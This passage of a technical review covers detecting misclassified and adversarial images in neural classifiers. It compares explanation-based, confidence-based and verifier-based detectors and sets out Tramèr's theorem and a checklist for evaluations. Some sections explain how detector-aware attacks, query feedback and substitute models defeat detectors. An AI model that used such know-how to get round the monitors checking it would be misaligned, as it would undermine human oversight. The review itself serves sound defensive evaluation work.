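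Wrong answers have larger explanations than right ones in every row, but attacks also enlarge explanations. On the ordinary network, explanations average 466 pixels for attacked images that are still labeled correctly and 399 for unaltered images that are mislabeled. A threshold of 430 pixels would therefore flag a typical failed attack and accept a typical ordinary error. An operator can't tell from size alone whether a large explanation indicates an error or an attack.

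Averages also don't show how much the groups overlap. Wu and colleagues collected 500 right and 500 wrong answers and trained a nearest-neighbour classifier to separate them using explanation size and softmax confidence. It was correct for 82% of held-out digits and 73% of held-out traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing. If the 82% applies equally to right and wrong answers, the likelihood ratio is 0.82/0.18, or 4.6. At the 6% error rate of the earlier example, fewer than one alarm in four would flag a wrong answer.

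Wu and colleagues found that explanation size alone was competitive with confidence at detecting errors, as measured by AUROC. They don't report how well the nearest-neighbour classifier does with confidence alone, so it is unclear how much explanation size adds to confidence.

Size worked better on OOD inputs. With a digit classifier, it separated digits from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.93 and from traffic signs with 0.98, better than confidence in both cases. But this is an easy test, because photographs and traffic signs look very different from handwritten digits.

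The guarantee takes a lot of computation. Producing one explanation took 28 seconds for a digit classifier with only 20 hidden neurons, and about six minutes for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

### Wrong answers with sensible explanations

A person reviewing an explanation is more likely to ask whether it makes sense than how large it is, but explanations of wrong answers can make sense too. *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019) shows an altered photo of a red-winged blackbird that a classifier took for another species. Its saliency map looks much like that of the original photo. This is unsurprising because the bird is still in the same place, and a saliency map shows where the evidence is but not what kind of evidence it is.

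They therefore trained a second model that used features from the attacked network to describe birds by their attributes. For a clean photo of a painted bunting, the description included "red belly" and "blue head". For the altered version, which the classifier labelled "herring gull", it included "white belly" and "white head", which describe a herring gull well.

A detector could still use the attribute model in another way, by flagging images for which the label based on the attributes differs from the classifier's. On one bird dataset, a weak attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 81% to 31%, while the accuracy of the attribute-based labels fell only from 77% to about 57%. The two labels must therefore have differed for at least about a quarter of the attacked images. However, the attack targeted only the classifier.

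In *Explanations as Defense* (2021), a slide presentation from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Moore, Nakhleh and colleagues expected attacks to leave concepts such as colour unchanged, since people can't see the perturbation. They trained linear models to recognise "yellow" and other concepts from a network's activations, then compared images of ordinary oranges, oranges altered to be labelled "lemon", and real lemons. The preliminary results suggested that attacks can change the concepts as well as the label, which would make the attacks harder to detect. These attacks could lead to any wrong class and tended to lead to a similar one, so attacks aimed at an unrelated class may behave differently.

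*UNAD+* (Alzubi and Stahl, 2026) gives similar examples from network security. It explains an intrusion detector's answers with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs for slightly changed copies of an input. LIME still produced coherent explanations for malicious traffic that the detector had missed, with the influential features favouring the wrong class on balance. Alzubi and Stahl consider this useful for debugging. They show representative cases but don't count how often this happens, and their detector was a random forest, not a neural network.

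*BarkNet-Lite* (2026), a paper on recognising trees from photos of their bark, reports that in misclassified images the heatmaps for the true and predicted species cover the same patch of bark. The classifier used the right part of the picture but mistook one texture for another.

Sometimes the explanations do differ between correct and incorrect predictions. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler explained four predictions of their hair-colour classifier, the attributions fell mostly on the hair in the two portraits it classified correctly and mostly on the face in the two it got wrong. Four portraits are too few to show how often this happens.

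### Heatmaps from four hospitals

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran a much larger test using chest X-rays. They trained two classifiers, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, on images from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then tested them on images of other patients from the same hospital and on images from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each classifier made 303,768 decisions about whether an image showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia. Between 47% and 66% of the positive answers were wrong, depending on the classifier and site.

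The main explanations were Grad-CAM heatmaps. Grad-CAM combines the activation maps of a late layer, weighting each by how strongly it raises the score of a class, and keeps the positive part. Chapagai and colleagues then measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest:

E = share of the heat inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, E is 1.5. If heatmaps revealed errors, correct positive answers should have a higher E than wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for separating the two groups. "Margin" is how far the classifier's output lies above the threshold for a positive answer:

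| Site | DenseNet-121, E | DenseNet-121, margin | ViT-B/16, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The heatmaps are close to chance in five of the six cases. The exception is DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, where they still do worse than the margin. The 0.62 there is also partly misleading, because the median AUROC was 0.53 when Chapagai and colleagues looked at each finding separately. The heatmap measure may therefore mostly separate findings that the classifier often gets wrong from those it gets wrong less often. Adding E to a detector based on the margin and another measure of confidence gave no meaningful improvement at any site, and the results rule out a gain of more than 0.011 in AUROC.

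E is a crude measure because a heatmap can lie entirely on the chest and still miss the diseased area. A finer measure might do better, but it would have to work without a radiologist marking that area.

### Can people spot the errors?

People might notice something in an explanation that a single number doesn't capture. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE*, with 19 studies of 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a bird photo and a classifier's explanation of its answer, then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

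Besides Grad-CAM, they tested three classifiers with built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to patches from training photos. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a participant's rejection, the share of wrong answers rejected divided by the share of right answers rejected:

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
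|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 67% | 1.2 |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% | 1.7 |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | 1.7 |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | 1.1 |

Participants accepted most wrong answers, and their rejections were at best about as informative as the pattern in the worked example.

In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71% of the time when the classifier was right but only 26% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When asked to pick the class that the classifier had predicted, they succeeded 54% of the time on its wrong answers. In those cases, the heatmaps helped people identify the classifier's answer but not the true one. The participants were not bird experts, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the setting was far from real use.

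Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, also gave 320 participants the predicted label and its confidence. A third of the images were adversarial, made with PGD. These are the shares of answers that participants judged correctly:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
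| Heatmap of the most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

A heatmap of the most conspicuous object, made by a separate model without using the classifier, was about as useful as Grad-CAM. Seeing the nearest training images helped participants on ImageNet but hurt them on dog breeds, perhaps because people who can't tell two breeds apart find the similar photos convincing. On adversarial images of dogs, participants did best when they saw only the classifier's confidence.

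Folke, Li and colleagues reached a more favourable result in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021). They asked 160 participants to predict which of two labels a classifier had given an image. Some images were unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence. Their statistical model implies that saliency maps raised a typical participant's success rate from about 26% to 49% on these photographs and from 27% to 44% on ordinary errors, but lowered it from 97% to 95% on correctly classified images.

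Whether this is an improvement depends on how common errors are. The classifier had misclassified about two thirds of the images in the experiment. If only 6% of its answers were wrong, the maps would gain about one percentage point on the errors and lose more than two on the correct answers.

Explanations from language models can mislead people in a similar way. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more convincing an explanation was, the worse people became at noticing wrong answers.

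### Finding missed defects with two heatmaps

The most promising evidence for explanations comes from factory inspection. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, don't judge whether one heatmap looks sensible. They compare heatmaps for different classes to find defective parts that a classifier has labelled "good":

1. Compute one Grad-CAM heatmap for "defect" and another for "good".
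2. Compute a third heatmap with FullGrad, a method that combines gradients from all layers. In this setting, it looks almost the same for both classes and highlights anything unusual in the image.
3. Reduce each heatmap to a region by keeping only its strong values.
4. Measure how well each Grad-CAM region overlaps with the FullGrad region, and subtract:

ΔIoU = IoU(defect, FullGrad) − IoU(good, FullGrad)

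IoU is the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The method flags a part if ΔIoU exceeds 0.2. Suppose the classifier has overlooked a scratch that FullGrad highlights. The heatmap for "defect" also highlights the scratch, and its IoU with FullGrad's region is 0.6. The heatmap for "good" covers the surrounding surface, and its IoU is 0.1. ΔIoU is the difference, 0.5, so the method flags the part.

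Dong and colleagues also tried to make faint defects more visible by first changing the image slightly to raise its "defect" score, in effect an attack used for inspection. The table gives results on the larger of two datasets for a VGG16 network and for a variant with an attention module. The ratio is again the likelihood ratio of an alarm:

| Network and method | Missed defects found | Good parts flagged | Ratio |
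|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, confidence below 0.95 | 2 of 19 | 13 of 887 | 7.2 |
| VGG16, heatmaps | 10 of 19 | 64 of 887 | 7.3 |
| VGG16, heatmaps after image change | 17 of 19 | 468 of 887 | 1.7 |
| Attention variant, heatmaps | 10 of 14 | 118 of 881 | 5.3 |
| Attention variant, heatmaps after image change | 14 of 14 | 631 of 881 | 1.4 |

A factory might be willing to recheck 74 parts to find ten missed defects, but finding all 14 in the last row means rechecking 645 of the 895 parts that the classifier had passed. Many of the good parts flagged had marks that resembled real defects.

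Dong and colleagues conclude that confidence can't reveal these errors, but they compared the two methods at different false positive rates. The heatmaps flagged five times as many missed defects as confidence did, but also five times as many good parts. Likelihood ratios usually fall as a threshold loosens, which favours the heatmaps, but the ratio for confidence is based on only two defects. A fair test would loosen the confidence threshold until it flagged 64 good parts, as the heatmaps did.

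The X-ray results suggest that confidence could match explanations at detecting errors. When DenseNet-121 missed a finding, its heatmap was more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was truly absent. Used as a warning, this concentration had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.78. Chapagai and colleagues interpret such cases as near misses, with strong evidence that fell just short of the threshold. The margin already reveals near misses, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.84 across the two classifiers and three sites.

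### Why the model answered and whether it was right

For networks such as DenseNet-121, which average the last layer's activation maps and feed the result to a linear output layer, the link between heatmap and answer is exact. If M is the heatmap for a class before Grad-CAM removes its negative values, z the logit, b the constant and N the number of locations in the map, then

Σ M(location) = N · (z − b)

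The heatmap divides the class score among the parts of the image, much as SHAP values divide it among neurons. If an altered ape photo gets as high a score for "bear" as a real bear photo, the two heatmaps must contain the same total evidence for "bear" and can differ only in how it is distributed over the image.

An explanation of this kind depends only on the input and the classifier. Whether the prediction is correct also depends on the true class, and whether the input was attacked depends on how it was produced. If a camera recorded the same pixels that an attacker produced, the explanation would be the same. An explanation can therefore indicate an error or an attack only through a measured statistical link, which may not hold in other settings.

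At the NIH, among positive answers given with equal confidence, those with heatmaps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong. A detector fitted there therefore predicted a slightly higher risk of error for more concentrated heatmaps. In Hanoi the relation was reversed, and adding the heatmap measure lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.023. Refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi corrected the direction of the relation but gave no clear improvement for positive answers.

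An explanation can show more directly why the classifier gave its answer. This can expose a bad reason, such as relying on a coloured patch that happens to appear with cats, even when the answer is right. An explanation can also help someone who has other information about the input. For example, a person who reads "white belly" next to a photo of a red-bellied bird can reject the label "herring gull", but only because they can see the bird.

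## Detection when the attacker knows about the detector

A statistical link between activations and errors can hold for every attack in a test and still fail when an attacker tries to break it. A detection score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attacks the detector was trained on and whether the attacker knew about the detector.

### Three levels of test

- **Known attacks.** The designer trains or tunes the detector on the same attack that the test uses.
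- **Unseen attacks.** The test uses an attack absent from the detector's training data. The attacker still targets only the classifier.
- **Detector-aware attacks.** The attacker knows how the detector works and tries to fool it and the classifier together.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested one detector at all three levels. It protects CLIP when CLIP is used as an image classifier. The detector measures how well an image matches a fixed set of general text prompts and reduces the pattern of matches to 43 numbers. Some of these record how much the pattern changes when the image is slightly blurred or shifted. A small network then judges the 43 numbers. These are its AUROCs on CIFAR-10 (the Flow attack warps the image slightly):

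| Attack | Known | Unseen, trained on PGD | Detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.989 | – | 0.824 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.996 | 0.904 | 0.786 |
| Flow | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.769 |

The scores fall at each level, and an attack's score in the first column does not predict its score in the last. Of the three attacks, Flow was the easiest to detect when the detector had trained on it and the hardest when the attacker took the detector into account.

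A detector that fails against attackers who don't know about it will also fail against one who does, because that attacker can still use the same attacks. For example, a detector that misses ordinary PGD images will miss them here too. Catching ordinary attacks doesn't guarantee success, however, because knowing about the detector gives the attacker more options. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten early detectors and found that detector-aware attacks could defeat all of them.

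A detector's measured score against a detector-aware attack is only an upper limit, since a better attack might lower it. For example, the custom attack by Raghuram and colleagues left out their detector's final score, and GraphRectify blocked some of the gradients that an attacker would want. If a detector catches more images from a detector-aware attack than from ordinary ones, the detector-aware attack was probably badly designed.

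Claims about detecting "unseen" attacks also need care. *NeuroTrace* trains one detector on a mixture of attacks and then tests it on each of them separately, and rightly does not count this as a test of unseen attacks. Training on BIM and testing on PGD is not much better, since Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, regard the two as nearly identical.

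### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone who has a robust detector can use it to build a robust classifier, although the classifier may be far too slow to run. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector doesn't have to identify the input's true class.

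The proof treats the classifier and detector as one system that either gives an input a label or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x, up to size ε, if it meets two conditions:

- it accepts x and labels it correctly;
- for every altered image within distance ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image.

Now suppose an attacker changes x into x̂, using a perturbation of size at most ε/2. The new classifier works as follows:

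1. Give x̂ to the system. If the system accepts it, return the label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts.
3. Return the label of the first accepted image, x′. If there is none, guess.

If the system is robust on x, this always gives the correct label. The search can't come back empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other image first, but that image is also close to x:

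distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system correctly labels every image it accepts within distance ε of the original image x, so its label for x′ is correct. If ε is 8 brightness steps, for example, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 4 steps and the search may change it by up to 4 more, so x′ is at most 8 steps from x.

The argument applies to each image separately, so if the system is robust to perturbations of size ε on 75% of images, the new classifier is robust to perturbations of size ε/2 on at least 75%. It also loses no accuracy on clean images.

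Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The search in the second step makes the classifier impractical. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to 4 steps in either direction, there are 9³⁰⁷² candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Gradient methods can search such a space without checking every image, but they are not guaranteed to find an accepted one.

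A similar construction works in reverse. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 becomes robust up to ε if it rejects any input within ε/2 of an image it labels differently, but it then also rejects clean images close to a class boundary. Ignoring computing time, the option to reject therefore at most doubles the perturbation size that a system can withstand.

Among defences with mathematical guarantees, detectors are about as robust as classifiers are to perturbations half the size. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compared a classifier that was provably robust on 39% of images to perturbations of size 4/255 with a detector that was provably robust on 37% at 8/255. At twice these sizes, the figures were 33% for the classifier and 32% for the detector.

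### What published detection rates imply

The theorem gives a way to check whether a published result is plausible. A system fails on an image only if the classifier mislabels the clean version, the detector wrongly flags it, or the detector misses an attack on it. The share of images on which the system is robust is therefore at least

TPR − FPR − clean error rate

On CIFAR-10, Raghuram and colleagues reported detecting at least 81% of adversarial inputs from their custom attack, with an L2 limit of 4, while wrongly flagging 20% of clean inputs. The classifier's error rate was 5%, so the system should be robust on at least 56% of images. By the theorem, a slow classifier would also be robust on at least 56% of images at an L2 limit of 2, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of was robust on 10%.

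Tramèr did this calculation for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best one available. Four are familiar from earlier sections:

| Detector | Images and limit ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
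| Layer-by-layer tests (Raghuram and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| LID (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST, L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |

This doesn't prove that the detectors fail, because no theorem rules out a slow classifier that is this robust. Tramèr doubts that one exists because a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. The constructed classifier uses no extra data, so its robustness would have to come from the search alone.

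The detection rates probably don't describe the worst case. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, but the calculation treats those results as if they covered every possible attack. The theorem doesn't contradict the narrower claim that a detector catches ordinary PGD images, and that claim doesn't imply a breakthrough.

The theorem also assumes that the measure of perturbation size obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure for printed patches does not, and that the system is fixed before the attack. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) drops the second assumption and lets the defender retrain on the unlabelled test images, including any altered ones. Its defence, guided by Tramèr's reverse construction, reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier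 without rejection. But the option to reject can double the size of perturbation a system withstands, so a classifier without rejection tested at 4/255 is arguably a fairer comparison. Tramèr puts the best of those at about 79%.

### Training a verifier on detector-aware attacks

If ordinary attacks leave a detector unprepared for an informed attacker, a designer can train it on detector-aware ones. Metzen and colleagues tried this in 2017, and *GAT* (2019) used a similar kind of training for separate detectors, one for each class the classifier might predict. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second network, the verifier, to check the classifier's answers:

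1. Train the classifier and freeze it. The verifier starts as a copy.
2. For each class, select up to 256 late-layer activations that best separate real members of the class from images altered to receive its label. Their typical values on clean images form the class's activation signature.
3. Prepare hard training images that fool the classifier, mislead the current verifier and produce activations close to the wrong class's signature.
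4. Train the verifier to give the true label for both clean and hard images, while keeping its answers on clean images close to the classifier's.

In use, the classifier chooses a class and the verifier's probability for that class determines the score:

score = 1 − verifier's probability for the predicted class

Suppose the classifier labels an altered ape photo "bear", but the verifier gives "bear" a probability of 0.1, so the score is 0.9. If 95% of the clean calibration images that the classifier labels "bear" score below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7 and the system rejects the photo.

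At this stage, the verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier, and the detector measures how much its predictions differ from the ordinary classifier's, without using the activation signatures. Tramèr's result would suggest this kind of solution, since the robust detection comes from a network trained to classify robustly.

The tests used ResNet-18 networks and 1,000 successful adversarial images per run, and the results are averages over three runs. All attacks took the verifier into account. The thresholds wrongly rejected 5.1% to 5.6% of clean images.

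| Images | PGD, AUROC | PGD images accepted | Carlini-Wagner (L2), AUROC | Carlini-Wagner images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 57% | 0.65 | 96% |
| SVHN | 0.81 | 57% | 0.72 | 95% |
| STL-10 | 0.80 | 51% | 0.88 | 38% |

The verifier missed more than half of the PGD images, but the four other detectors that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked directly did far worse. Softmax confidence, energy, a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and a logistic regression on activations accepted 97% to 100% of the adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, their AUROCs were between 0.01 and 0.03, so they nearly always scored adversarial images as more normal than clean ones.

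That result also casts doubt on the detector-aware scores for CLIP. In the CLIP experiments, a Mahalanobis detector kept an average AUROC of 0.69 on CIFAR-10. The networks and the versions of the Mahalanobis distance differ, but the gap between 0.69 and 0.01 is so large that the attacks on CLIP may have been weaker. If they were, the CLIP detector's scores of 0.77 to 0.82 are probably too high as well.

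By contrast, the verifier's results pass Tramèr's plausibility check. On CIFAR-10, it caught 43% of PGD images with a false positive rate of 5.6%, and the classifier's error rate was 7%. These figures imply a robust accuracy of about 30% at half the perturbation size, well below the 79% that classifiers had already reached at that size.

Nearly all the benefit came from training on detector-aware attacks. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, removing this training lowered the AUROC against PGD from 0.82 to 0.01. The signatures made detection worse. A verifier trained without them had an AUROC of 0.83 against PGD and accepted 51% of the attacked images, compared with 0.79 and 57% for the full method. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images, but this doesn't make up for the worse detection, because the classifier supplies the final label and the AUROC already reflects how the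 verifier scores clean images.

The verifier was trained only on PGD attacks with an L∞ limit of 8/255. It did equally well against two other L∞ attacks, but these are mild tests of unseen attacks because both used the same limit and one, which started from AutoAttack images, finished with PGD steps.

The verifier may have failed against the Carlini-Wagner attack partly because the perturbations were larger than those it trained on. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the L∞ limit in training, gives an L2 distance of 1.7, while the Carlini-Wagner attack could go up to 3.0. At STL-10's original size of 96 by 96 pixels, the same L∞ limit allows an L2 distance of up to 5.2. If the experiment kept that size, the verifier had trained on larger perturbations than it later faced, which would explain why it did best on STL-10.

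Each attack also had to produce a wrong label assigned in advance. An attacker who would settle for any wrong label could choose the one the verifier is most likely to accept, so the acceptance rates could be higher in practice.

### Attackers with limited knowledge

Few real attackers have a copy of the detector. The attackers who fooled the commercial phishing detector used only simple image edits. A detector that catches such attempts is useful even if an expert with full access could defeat it.

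*Shapes are not enough* (2026) tested a detector on adversarial inputs made mostly against other training runs of the same model. These inputs fooled the unprotected model about 70% of the time, and adding the detector reduced this to between 5% and 8%. But the attacks seem to have targeted only the classifiers, so the result covers attackers who lack the model's exact weights and ignore the detector.

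An attacker who knows only what kind of detector is in use can train a substitute and practise on it, because adversarial inputs often transfer between networks. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing this case when a detector withstands unaware attackers but fails against fully informed ones. In other cases the result is already clear. If the detector fails against unaware attackers, a partly informed attacker can use the same attack. If it withstands fully informed attackers, a partly informed one has no advantage over them.

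Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should assume their method is public, but they accept a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. A detector's weights meet the first condition only if the detector is easy to retrain. Whether they meet the second depends on what the system reveals, because an attacker who learns immediately whether each input was flagged can use that information to improve the next attempt.

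Limiting queries helps, especially if the operator also delays or hides the detector's decisions. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks that use only the final label can rival the best white-box attacks, but need many more queries. A query limit makes an attack harder without making the detector more robust, and it offers no protection against inputs prepared on a substitute model.

Limits on computing power can also matter in principle. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that every learnable classification task has an attack that fools every defender with roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, a defence that withstands every attacker with roughly the square root of the defender's resources, or both. For example, the weaker side might have a million operations and the stronger side a trillion. The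 theorem doesn't establish which of the two exists for a given task, so it can't show that any particular detector is secure.

A claim that a detector works against limited attackers is reasonable if it states the limits. Others can't test the claim that a detector "catches 90% of attacks" unless it also specifies the attacker's limits, such as having 1,000 queries and being unable to see the detector's decisions.

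### What a credible report contains

The recommendations of Carlini and Wagner and Carlini and colleagues, together with the problems in the studies above, suggest what to look for in a report on a new detector:

- **A stated attacker.** The report says what the attacker wants, knows and may change, including the size limit and any limit on queries.
- **Clean inputs.** The test includes ordinary inputs, among them those that the classifier gets wrong, and gives the classifier's accuracy with and without the detector. If the system must tolerate harmless noise, noisy inputs belong in the test too.
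- **Error rates at a fixed threshold.** The designer sets one threshold on separate data and reports the TPR and FPR it produces for every attack. Carlini and Wagner ask for at least the TPR at an FPR of 1%. An AUROC alone isn't enough for Tramèr's check.
- **Unseen attacks.** These differ in method and in how they measure perturbation size, and include some that don't use gradients.
- **Detector-aware attacks.** These target the complete system. They should succeed more often than ordinary attacks, and more often still as the size limit grows. If they don't, the attack probably has a fault.
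- **Settings fixed in advance.** Layers, thresholds and other choices are final before the last test. AmI, which needed a different setting for each attack, shows what can go wrong otherwise.
- **More than one dataset, and public code.** Carlini and Wagner found that success on MNIST often didn't carry over to CIFAR-10.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares the final test, in which the attacker knows about the detector, to a test set, which loses its value if the designer keeps adjusting the system to it. After any change to the detector, the attacker gets another chance to adapt. *Learning to Verify* follows part of this advice by using separate sets of images to train the verifier, choose the best version, set the thresholds and run the final test.

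The same 2018 paper recommends counting an image as a success for the attacker if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose that, out of ten images, one attack evades the detector on images 1 to 4 and another on images 5 to 8. Each attack has a success rate of 40%, so the average is also 40%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 80% of the images.

Carlini and colleagues warn that satisfying their checklist does not prove a defence works, because a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item. The designer still has to work out which attack is most likely to defeat the particular detector, and then try it.
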